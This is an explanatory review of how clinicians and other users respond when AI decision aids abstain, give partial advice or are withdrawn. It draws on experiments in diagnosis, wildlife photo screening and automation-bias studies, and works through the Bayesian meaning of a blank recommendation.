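# How People Rely on AI Advice That Is Partial or Withdrawn in High-Stakes Decisions

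## What partial and withdrawn advice are, and what counts as relying on them

Doctors, pilots and loan officers make many of their decisions with advice from software. The advice may be a probability, a warning or a recommended action, and it is often incomplete. A tool may answer only some of the questions its user has to settle, give no advice on a particular case, or be withdrawn after people have built their working habits around it. Researchers study what users do in these situations, and whether they decide better or worse than they would have without the tool.

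For example, a patient may arrive at a hospital short of breath. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), and a patient can have any combination of them, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A decision-support tool uses the chest X-ray, laboratory results and vital signs to score each cause from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more suggests that the patient has the condition. For this patient, it shows 80 for heart failure and 15 for COPD. For pneumonia, it shows the words "the model defers to you" instead of a score, and the doctor still has to decide whether to give antibiotics.

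The scores are made up for illustration, but the tool exists. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. It uses selective prediction, which means the model shows a prediction only where its developers expect it to be reliable and otherwise leaves the case to a person. The blank row is meant to indicate nothing about whether the patient has pneumonia, but doctors may not be able to treat it that way. The clinicians in this experiment left more patients who needed treatment untreated when the tool deferred than when they worked without AI.

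### Four situations, disclosed or not

The blank row is an abstention, which means the tool gives no recommendation where it would otherwise have given one. Here it abstains on one part of a case, but it could also abstain on the whole case and show no scores for this patient. A tool can also answer every question in less detail than it could, for instance by showing the labels "likely" and "unlikely" instead of scores, so that a 52 and a 97 look the same. Partial advice includes both the missing row and the coarse label. Advice is withdrawn when the tool stops being available to someone who has been using it and who still has the habits they formed with it.

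Jabbour and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment, on a wildlife conservation task, showed people either all of the AI's input or none of it. They argue that its conclusions do not carry over directly to a screen that shows some of the AI's answers and withholds others.

Each situation comes in a disclosed form, in which the user knows that advice is limited or missing, and an undisclosed one.

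| Situation | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on a whole case | The screen reads "no assessment for this patient" | A monitor stays quiet because it lacks data, and looks as it does when all is well |
| Answers to some parts only | The pneumonia row reads "the model defers to you" | The list has no pneumonia row |
| Less detail | "Likely", with a note that the tool has a score it does not show | "Likely", and nothing else |
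| Withdrawal | The hospital announces the date on which the tool goes | An alert stops firing after a software change |

Undisclosed withdrawal happens by accident in hospitals. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart drug. The alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another computer system. Doctors who had grown used to the reminder then saw no alert, whether a patient was overdue for the test or did not need one. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that such faults often persist for long periods, and that alerts which fail to fire are particularly hard to detect.

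Systems also differ in how much they disclose. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the abstention policy, which is the rule for when a system stays silent, from the "user-facing abstention regime", which is what users are told about that rule and then experience in use. A user may know that a tool sometimes abstains and that it has abstained on this case, but not why. The message in the pneumonia row, for example, discloses the gap without giving a reason for it.

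### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following an aid's advice, or treating a lack of advice as an answer, when one's own judgement would have done better. A driver over-relies if she knows a bridge is closed but follows her satnav to it anyway. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that would have improved the decision. The same driver under-relies if she dismisses a correct warning of a traffic jam and gets stuck in it. Older work on automation calls these misuse and disuse. Both definitions compare the decision with what the person would have done alone. If a doctor would have missed a case of pneumonia without the tool, missing it with the tool is still an error, but the tool did not cause it.

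Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking, is one cause of over-reliance. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is a standard reference on it. The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's "correction" of a correctly spelled surname. An omission error is failing to act because the aid did not prompt one to, as when she leaves "form" where she meant "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. Other authors classify the same behaviour by whether the aid has given an alert. They call it compliance when people act on an alert, and reliance when people take no action because there is no alert.

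Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) trace it to seeing the algorithm err. In their example, a driver who leaves his usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late shrugs it off, but if the GPS had suggested the same detour, he would be reluctant to use it again. An abstention is not an error, so the definition does not settle whether abstaining makes people similarly reluctant to use a tool.

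In the hospital case, the doctor could over-rely on the missing pneumonia score in two plausible ways. She may read the blank as "no pneumonia", as if the tool had looked and found nothing. Or she may not interpret the blank at all and give too much weight to the scores she can see. Heart failure is at 80 and explains the breathlessness, so she stops considering pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues offer both explanations for their result, and relate the second to availability bias, the tendency to judge things likely because they come easily to mind.

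The patient goes without antibiotics in either case, so counting untreated patients cannot distinguish the two errors. An experiment that varied the visible scores might do so. If doctors read the blank as a negative finding, they should undertreat whether the heart failure score is 80 or 15. If they instead overweight the visible scores, they should undertreat most when a high score offers a ready explanation.

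A doctor could also make the opposite mistake and read a deferral as a hint of disease, which would lead to overtreatment. This too treats the absence of advice as a judgement about the patient. Clinicians in the deferral group had to pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options before they could go on. The right answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The wrong options were that it believed the patient had the condition and that it believed the patient did not.

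Under-reliance on partial advice means giving too little weight to the numbers the tool does provide. The doctor sees that the tool could not give a number for pneumonia, concludes that it is not much good, and discounts its correct 80 for heart failure. After a withdrawal, there is no advice left to discount, but past over-reliance shows up when people do worse without the aid than they did before they had it, or worse than colleagues who never used it.

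### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of decisions that match the advice. It overstates reliance, since a competent doctor and a good tool will often reach the same answer independently. Switching measures the advice's influence more directly. People commit to an answer, see the advice and answer again, and the researcher counts how many of those who first disagreed with the tool switch to its answer.

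Switching can also be a sign of reliance on missing advice. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes breast screening with software that marks suspicious areas on X-ray images. Under the procedure, readers who have decided to recall a woman for tests must not drop the recall after they see the computer's marks. A reader who does so has changed their decision to match the lack of a mark, and a log of both decisions would record the change.

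Dietvorst and colleagues measured reliance through a financial stake instead of agreement with advice. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their cash bonus over a whole series of predictions. This choice measures willingness to hand over the task rather than to follow one recommendation among many.

Researchers can use these measures to distinguish good reliance from bad only if they know whether the advice was right. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the advice was always appropriate, so accepting it more often was necessarily better. When an aid is sometimes wrong, researchers need to measure accuracy separately for cases where the advice was right, wrong or absent. Early work on automation bias shows how much this separation can matter.

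*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that appears to be the one in the 1999 paper. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. It was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not.

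| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses, 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed, six events on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | does not apply |

Overall, the aid helped. But on the six silent events, students with the aid missed about 40 per cent of what their own instruments showed, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That matches the results for the events on which the aid failed but contradicts the overall result, so anyone citing this experiment for or against automation should specify which events they mean.

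Accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of error changes. The false negative rate is the share of patients with pneumonia who get no antibiotics, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without pneumonia who get them. Suppose 50 patients have pneumonia and 50 do not. Without any tool, doctors miss 15 cases and treat 15 patients needlessly. With a tool that leaves the pneumonia row blank, they miss 20 and treat 10 needlessly. Accuracy is 70 per cent both times, but the false negative rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent.

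That example uses a no-AI baseline, which is how the same people decide the same kind of case without AI. The effect of an abstention is the error rate when the tool abstains minus the baseline error rate. If the difference is zero, the abstention is neutral. According to Jabbour and colleagues, most evaluations of selective prediction never measure this difference. These evaluations combine separate records of human and machine decisions in a simulation, and assume that a person facing an abstention behaves like a person with no AI. Comparing abstention only with full advice is not enough, because doctors can make fewer errors when a tool abstains than when it shows wrong scores, but still make more errors than they would without AI.

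Even a clean difference from baseline does not establish why people erred. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" for this reason. False prompts take time and attention, and a reader busy dismissing them may search the rest of the image less thoroughly. She then misses more with the tool than without it, even though she never deferred to it. They also argue that a user who has learned that unmarked areas are usually harmless is drawing a reasonable conclusion from experience. The doctor whose thyroid alert had broken was in a similar position. Her lapse still counts as over-reliance here because the definition concerns the outcome and assigns no blame.

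Many studies ask people how much they trust a tool, which is easier than observing them. Alberdi and colleagues review some work in which stated trust predicted how often people used an aid. But *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that the correlation across people between trust, an attitude, and dependence, a behaviour, was quite low on average. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, yet they still relied on its silence instead of checking the gauges. When stated trust and behaviour disagree, behaviour is the better guide to what will happen to the patient.

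### What makes a decision high-stakes

High-stakes decisions are those in which an error does serious harm, and usually one kind of error does more harm than the other. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure. If a missed pneumonia in the example above is four times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, the doctors without a tool have a loss of 75 (15 misses at four each, plus 15 needless courses), and the doctors with the blank row have a loss of 90, although both groups are equally accurate. False alarms can also be the worse error, as when a breast screening programme recalls so many healthy women that it runs out of capacity for those who have cancer.

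Time is also often short, and feedback comes late or never. Wolczynski and colleagues point to physicians who do not learn how their diagnoses turned out, and to financial advisers who may wait months or years to see the result of an investment. Someone in that position cannot find out whether the advice a tool withheld would have helped.

Experiments reproduce only some of these conditions. Wolczynski and colleagues never told their participants who had been right, which imitates missing feedback, but the decisions were exercises in an online study. In Skitka's experiment, gauges returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, which created time pressure, but participants were not flying a real aircraft. Dietvorst's laboratory participants could earn an extra dollar for each accurate forecast. Jabbour and colleagues recruited clinicians who treat this condition and built their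 cases from real patients, which is closer to practice than most studies in this literature. But their participants completed an online survey of about 20 minutes for a $50 gift card, and Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to be right on a ward might change how much clinicians rely on the tool.

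## What a missing recommendation means in theory

When a decision aid's screen is blank, users may not know why, and the reason affects what they should conclude. Similarly, silence from a smoke detector is good evidence that there is no fire if the detector works, but no evidence if its battery is flat. Experimenters can use probability theory to work out what users should conclude in each case and compare that with what they actually conclude.

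### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (holding back when there is none) are separate responses to a warning system. In the study, students did a task that resembled running a production plant, with an indicator that sometimes gave a warning. They adjusted only partly to how trustworthy the warnings were and kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

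In principle, compliance should depend on the aid's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, while reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. If a smoke detector catches every fire but also goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner has good reason to check the kitchen before calling the fire brigade, but no reason to look for fires while it is quiet. If a detector never gives a false alarm but misses half of all fires, its owner should leave at once when it sounds, but treat its silence as only weak evidence that there is no fire.

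People do not fully separate the two. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. Eight students had no aid and eight had a perfect one. Another eight had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the last eight had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

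Students whose aid missed failures still trusted its alerts. They responded to a correct alarm in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They watched the gauge more closely when the aid was silent, and their joystick control suffered, as the theory predicts. But students whose aid gave false alarms also watched the gauge during silences, although their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. These students controlled the joystick worse than students who had no aid at all. Misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance.

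Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, because a user can spot a false alarm immediately but may never find out about a miss. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each grid they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and after each answer they learned whether it was right. In one group, 90 per cent of the green cues were correct but only 75 per cent of the red ones. These students gave the green cues no weight. When 95 per cent of the red cues were correct, students used the green ones, even though these were no more accurate than before. Changing the accuracy of the green cues made no difference to how students treated the red ones.

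Ease of noticing cannot fully explain that result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them check for themselves. Both experiments used small groups of students, but the effect was in the same direction in each. If it carries over to hospitals, a tool that raises too many false alarms would also lose its users' trust when it correctly raises no alarm.

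### Three meanings of a blank screen

When a warning system is switched on and gives no warning, that is in effect a negative result. An AI tool may also show nothing because it is switched off or has abstained. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them are ill. A tool flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Of the 830 patients without a flag, 20 are ill, so a patient without a flag has a 2.4 per cent chance of being ill.

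Now suppose the server fails at random. A patient who arrives during a failure has the same 10 per cent chance of illness as anyone else in the clinic. Finally, suppose the tool abstains on difficult cases, which include 15 of the ill patients (15 per cent) and 45 of the healthy ones (5 per cent). Of these 60 patients, 15 are ill, so a patient on whom the tool abstains has a 25 per cent chance of illness.

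What the doctor should do depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless treatment, treatment is worthwhile once the chance of illness passes 20 per cent. We also assume that a cheap test is worth ordering above 5 per cent.

| Why the screen is blank | Chance of illness | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ran and raised no flag | 2.4% | Send the patient home |
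| The tool was off at random | 10% | Order the test |
| The tool abstained | 25% | Treat |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, *a* is the share of ill patients who get a blank, and *b* is the share of healthy patients who get one, then

chance of illness given a blank = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

How far a blank should move the doctor's opinion depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Here the odds of illness start at 1 to 9. An absent flag multiplies them by 20/90, a random failure by 1, and an abstention by 3. If a tool abstained at a higher rate on healthy patients than on ill ones, the ratio would be below 1 and an abstention would lower the odds of illness.

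The same multiplication applies to the doctor's estimate from her own examination. If she puts the chance of illness at 30 per cent, an absent flag should lower it to about 9 per cent and an abstention should raise it to 56 per cent. This holds only if the tool's behaviour provides information independent of what she has seen. If the tool abstained because of the same ambiguous shadow that made her suspicious, she would be counting the shadow twice.

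The example also shows how much disclosure can help. If the 60 abstentions are among the 830 unflagged patients and the tool does not mark them, a doctor who knows the tool's record sees 830 patients with a 2.4 per cent risk, and reasonably sends them all home. If the tool does mark its abstentions, she sees 770 patients with a risk of 0.6 per cent and 60 with a risk of 25 per cent. Treating all 60 catches 15 illnesses but means 45 needless treatments, which is worthwhile when a missed illness counts four times as much as a needless treatment. She could not work this out from the words "the model defers to you" alone, because she would also need to know how often the tool abstains on ill and on healthy patients.

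### How selective prediction works

Which patients get no recommendation depends on the rule the developers choose. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea of abstaining to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may "reject" a case, or return no answer for it. Chow studied which cases a classifier should reject, and the trade-off between how many it rejects and how accurate it is on the rest.

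*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes a simple version of the rule, in which a correct answer has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty α between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.2 and that the model gives each patient a score equal to the chance that the patient is ill. For a patient with a score of 0.9, answering "ill" has an expected penalty of 0.1, which is lower than the penalty for abstaining, so the model should answer. For a patient with a score of 0.6, "ill" is still the better answer, but its expected penalty is 0.4, so the model should abstain. The model therefore defers to a person when the score is between 0.2 and 0.8. Raising α narrows this interval, and at 0.5 it disappears, because the better of two answers never has an expected penalty above 0.5.

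Bondi and colleagues instead set their interval by limiting how much work people could take on. Their model sorted wildlife photographs into those with and without an animal. They tested many pairs of lower and upper bounds on past data to find the pair that made the combined system most accurate without exceeding a given share of deferrals. They settled on deferring 1 per cent of images, which they estimated would take at most three hours of human time a month, against 302 hours for checking every image. The rule picked out difficult images well. The model was right on 97.8 per cent of the images it kept and would have been right on only 57.7 per cent of those it deferred.

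The share of cases that a model answers is its coverage. As the interval widens, coverage falls, and accuracy on the remaining cases should rise if the scores are good. But developers cannot just maximise accuracy on the cases the model answers, because by this measure the best model would appear to be one that always abstains, as Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. The errors made by whoever decides the deferred cases also count.

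The interval also explains why patients in the clinic example were more likely to be ill when the model abstained. Only 10 per cent of patients in that example are ill. If the scores are accurate and the model defers when they are between 0.2 and 0.8, every deferred patient has at least a 20 per cent chance of being ill, twice the average. For any uncommon disease, patients deferred because of middling scores will have a higher than average risk.

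A tool may defer because its score is middling, but Kompa and colleagues also describe estimates that are unstable because the patient is unlike those in the training data, such as someone whose organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. A deferral on this patient may have nothing to do with whether they are ill. If a tool shows the same message for both kinds of deferral, its user cannot tell whether to worry more about the patient or just ignore the tool.

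### Team accuracy and the assumption about people

If *d* is the share of cases that the model defers, the accuracy of the person and the model together is

team accuracy = (1 − *d*) × model accuracy on kept cases + *d* × human accuracy on deferred cases.

The formula shows that team accuracy may reveal little about how well people handle deferred cases. Suppose that rewording the deferral message raises human accuracy on those cases by 3.5 percentage points, about the effect Bondi and colleagues found in their camera-trap experiment. If the model defers 1 per cent of cases, team accuracy rises by 0.035 points, or between three and four more correct decisions in 10,000. If it defers 20 per cent, team accuracy rises by 0.7 points, or 70 more correct decisions in 10,000. The benefit to each deferred patient is the same in both systems. When a model defers few cases, an evaluation that reports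 only team accuracy could easily miss a serious problem with how people handle them.

To use the formula, researchers need a figure for human accuracy on deferred cases. Most take it from decisions that people made without any AI. Konuk and colleagues, for example, used a fixed set of readings by 66 doctors in a dataset of 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours. At each level of coverage, they added the model's errors on the cases it kept to the doctors' errors on the others. The best combinations beat both doctors and models working alone, and for images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines they also used 75 per cent less of the doctors' time. Beyond a certain point, referring more cases to doctors made the results worse.

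These figures depend on people handling a deferred case as if no AI existed, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues criticise. There are reasons to doubt it even without experimental evidence.

Deferred cases are harder than average for people as well as for the model. Konuk and colleagues found that doctors made more errors on the patients about whom their models were less certain. A developer who puts doctors' overall accuracy into the formula will overestimate the team's accuracy. Suppose a model keeps 80 per cent of cases and is right on 95 per cent of those, while doctors are right on 90 per cent of all cases but only 75 per cent of the deferred ones. Using doctors' overall accuracy gives a team accuracy of 94 per cent, but the true figure is 91 per cent.

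Researchers can avoid this mistake by using human readings of the cases the model would defer, as Konuk and colleagues did. But the doctors who made those readings saw hard cases scattered among easy ones, whereas a doctor who takes the cases a selective model defers may see hard cases all day. She might tire or lose confidence, or she might do better, since Bondi and colleagues suggest that people may concentrate harder when they expect a difficult case.

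The deferral also gives the doctor information about the patient. In the clinic example, an abstention should raise the doctor's estimate of illness from 10 to 25 per cent, and a doctor who decided as if no AI existed would be ignoring that evidence. So the assumption fails even for a rational user, unless abstentions are equally common among ill and healthy patients or the user does not know that the model has abstained. Konuk and colleagues acknowledge that testing many ways of combining doctors and models would require either new data on human decisions or a reliable simulation of them.

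### How well clinical models choose when to abstain

Everything so far assumes that the model's scores identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to be cautious about that assumption.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients have the condition, so that 30 per cent of those given a probability of 0.3 have it. One model, MedFuse, combines chest X-rays with time-series data from the patient's record. Its average calibration error across the 25 conditions was 2.08 percentage points, but among patients who had the condition being predicted, it was 49.20 points. "Other upper respiratory disease" had both the lowest overall error (0.68) and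 the highest error among patients who had the condition (92.06).

Both figures can be true of the same model when a condition is rare. If 5 patients in 100 have it and the model gives all 100 a score of 0.05, its probabilities are right on average, so its overall calibration error is zero. But for the five who are ill, it assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the wrong answer. A rule that defers to a doctor only when the score is between 0.2 and 0.8 would refer none of the five.

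Lechuga López and colleagues call this class-dependent miscalibration and describe the models as overconfident. But the imaginary model shows that a large error among ill patients can occur even when the probabilities are right, if the model cannot distinguish ill patients from the rest. Adjusting its confidence would not fix that. Either way, the doctor faces the same danger, because the patients the model misses are among those for whom its predictions appear most certain.

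The consequences for selective prediction were mixed. A common measure of how well a model ranks patients is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. For MedFuse this was 0.739 over all patients. It should have risen as the model deferred its uncertain cases, but averaged over different deferral thresholds it was 0.705. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because very few ill patients remain at the strictest thresholds, which makes the measure unstable. Still, the conditions with the largest errors among ill patients tended to gain least from deferral, both in MedFuse and in two other model designs. Giving more weight to rare conditions in training reduced those errors but did not consistently improve deferral. The study used a single intensive-care dataset and involved no doctors, so it shows which cases the models would have deferred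 but not how doctors would have responded.

Language models can also ask for more information when they are unsure. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic patient cases, each with 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the evidence revealed. In each of the resulting 200 situations, the model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The models were not told how much evidence was hidden.

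The three models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, they disagreed on 37 of the 50 cases. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92 per cent of those cases, while Qwen asked for more information in half of them, although there was none left to give. Some of the disagreement may come from settings, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's extended reasoning and left the other two models on their defaults. Whatever the cause, if a hospital replaced one model with another, the tool would start to abstain on different patients, and what doctors had learned about its abstentions would no longer apply.

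Being able to ask did not make Qwen more reliable either. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 137 diagnoses, of which 105 were correct (77 per cent). When it could also ask, it made 108, of which 78 were correct (72 per cent), judging by the published changes in its rates. It answered fewer cases and was slightly less accurate on those it answered, whereas selective prediction is meant to make a model more accurate on the cases it answers. With the option to ask, 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or referrals, but it no longer reached 43 of the 105 correct ones. Yang and Wu could not say how many of the referrals were appropriate, because their cases specified the correct diagnosis but not whether a clinician should take over.

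## Experiments in which the AI abstains from a case or part of one

Two experiments have examined how people decide when a model abstains from a case or part of one. In one, members of the public looked for animals in photographs on which a model had abstained, and they were more accurate when they knew that it had abstained. In the other, clinicians diagnosed and treated patients for whom a model had withheld some of its scores, and they left more patients untreated than they had without AI.

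### Abstention on a whole photograph

Bondi and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten contain no animal, because heat and wind can also trigger the cameras. When there is an animal, it may be camouflaged, far away or partly out of the frame.

The 198 participants earned a flat £7 for a survey of 20 to 30 minutes. They practised with an AI's help on ten examples, nine of which came with a correct prediction. They then judged 80 images on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The model had abstained on all 80, and the prediction it would have made was right for half.

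Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The model had deferred on every image, but participants were not told this. Images with no message were therefore undisclosed abstentions, and images with only the note were disclosed ones.

| Accuracy on deferred images | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
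|---|---|---|
| No note about the deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Note that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from averages in the paper. The note raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the prediction was hidden, while showing the prediction lowered accuracy with or without the note. Participants did worst when they saw a wrong prediction without the note. They were then right only 41.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. With the other messages, they were right on about half of the images the model got wrong.

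Half of the predictions were correct, but the benefit of the correct ones and the harm of the wrong ones did not cancel out, because images that were hard for the model were also hard for people. A distant antelope on the horizon, for example, is difficult for both. When participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3 per cent of the images that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5 per cent of those it had misclassified.

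Suppose that 100 people look at an image that the model got right. At the rates found in the experiment, about 66 would answer correctly without the prediction, and seeing it would lead about five of the other 34 to the correct answer. If the model got the image wrong, about 51 would answer correctly without the prediction, and seeing it would mislead about nine of them. The prediction swayed a similar share of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with it, 15 per cent when it was right and 17 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good, mainly because more people would have disagreed with them.

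Showing participants the model's prediction raised their agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when their own confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high.

Without the note, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. These results imply that showing predictions without the note helps only if the model is right on more than 63 per cent of the deferred images, which is the break-even point (8.7 divided by 13.8). The model was right on 57.7 per cent of all the images it deferred in testing, so showing its predictions would have slightly lowered accuracy. Other tools may well fall below their own break-even points, because a model abstains on the cases where its predictions are least reliable.

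It is less clear why the note helped. Participants may have concentrated harder, as Bondi and colleagues believe, but there are no data on how long they spent on each image. Knowing about a deferral may not matter in every task. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, described in the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated work to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation.

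The images without a message are also not a true no-AI baseline, because participants had just practised with the AI and saw its messages on most of the other images. Someone who reads "AI model deferred" on one image may wonder why the next has no message, and perhaps assume that it is easier. The 3.5 points measure the difference between disclosed and undisclosed abstention, but do not show whether people would have done better or worse with no AI in the survey.

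Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or more expert users. They gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti images. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the effects of the messages combined slightly differently.

### Abstention on part of a diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues studied partial abstention with 45 real patients who had acute respiratory failure. A model scored each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, producing 135 scores in total. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

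The model was right on 75 per cent of its scores. Jabbour and colleagues chose 28 scores that the tool could withhold, of which only 10 per cent were correct. They included a few correct scores because a real tool would sometimes withhold good advice. The other 107 scores were 91 per cent accurate and always visible.

Each of the 259 clinicians assessed nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every score, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28. Three of these six patients had at least one affected condition. The table covers only decisions about the affected conditions.

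| Decisions on the 28 affected conditions | No AI | Mostly wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis: correct decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

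An earlier version of the paper, *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, reported somewhat higher accuracy in all three situations.

Wrong scores led clinicians to treat more patients who did not need treatment and fewer who did. Withholding those scores eliminated the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Out of 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 31 on their own, 41 when they saw the wrong scores and 42 when the tool withheld them.

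For a patient with pneumonia, a pneumonia score below 50 is wrong because it suggests that the patient does not have it. Clinicians who saw mostly wrong scores of this kind missed about as many treatments as clinicians who saw the deferral message, so for patients who needed treatment, a deferral was about as harmful as a wrong all-clear.

Deferrals did not seem to discourage clinicians from using the scores they could still see. On the 107 other conditions, treatment accuracy was 76 per cent without AI, 81 per cent among clinicians who saw every score and 83 per cent among those who saw some deferrals. If we weight the results by the number of conditions, clinicians would make the right treatment decision about 73 per cent of the time without AI, 75 per cent with every score visible and 77 per cent with the unreliable scores withheld. Overall accuracy was therefore highest with the tool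 that abstained, although clinicians who used it missed more treatments where it had deferred.

### How strong the evidence of undertreatment is

The results for diagnosis are more favourable to abstention than those for treatment. When the tool deferred, diagnostic accuracy was almost back to its level without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues chose their sample size to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy, so the weaker evidence for a rise in missed diagnoses is worth reporting alongside the rise in missed treatments.

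Signal detection theory can help to explain the difference. It separates how well people distinguish ill patients from healthy ones from how ready they are to call a patient ill. The usual measure of the ability to distinguish patients is

d′ = *z*(share of ill patients called ill) − *z*(share of healthy patients called ill),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. For treatment decisions, the "ill" are the patients who need the treatment.

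The rates in the table give a d′ for diagnosis of 0.86 without AI, 0.30 with mostly wrong scores and 0.91 with deferrals. When the tool deferred, clinicians distinguished patients about as well as they had on their own, but they were more reluctant to diagnose the condition. For treatment, the values are 0.75, 0.10 and 0.43, so clinicians also seem to have become worse at choosing whom to treat. Reluctance alone would have reduced needless treatments, but needless treatments did not fall. These are rough calculations from rounded averages, but they suggest that a reminder to treat more readily would not have fixed the problem.

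A bigger weakness is that every clinician saw the no-AI patients first, so anything that changes over a 20-minute survey could look like an effect of the tool. For instance, clinicians who tire or start to hurry might prescribe less towards the end.

Comparing the two groups with AI avoids this problem, because both saw the AI at the same stage. Clinicians who saw deferrals gave fewer needless treatments than those who saw the wrong scores (41 against 55 per cent) and missed about as many necessary ones (42 against 41 per cent). The evidence that withholding wrong scores prevents overtreatment is therefore stronger than the evidence that deferrals cause undertreatment, which depends on the comparison with the first three patients. A third group that saw all nine patients without AI would have been a better test. The group with deferrals missed fewer treatments on the 107 other conditions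 than it had without AI (11 against 15 per cent), which is some evidence against a general tendency to prescribe less over time. But clinicians had accurate scores for those conditions, which could have hidden such a tendency.

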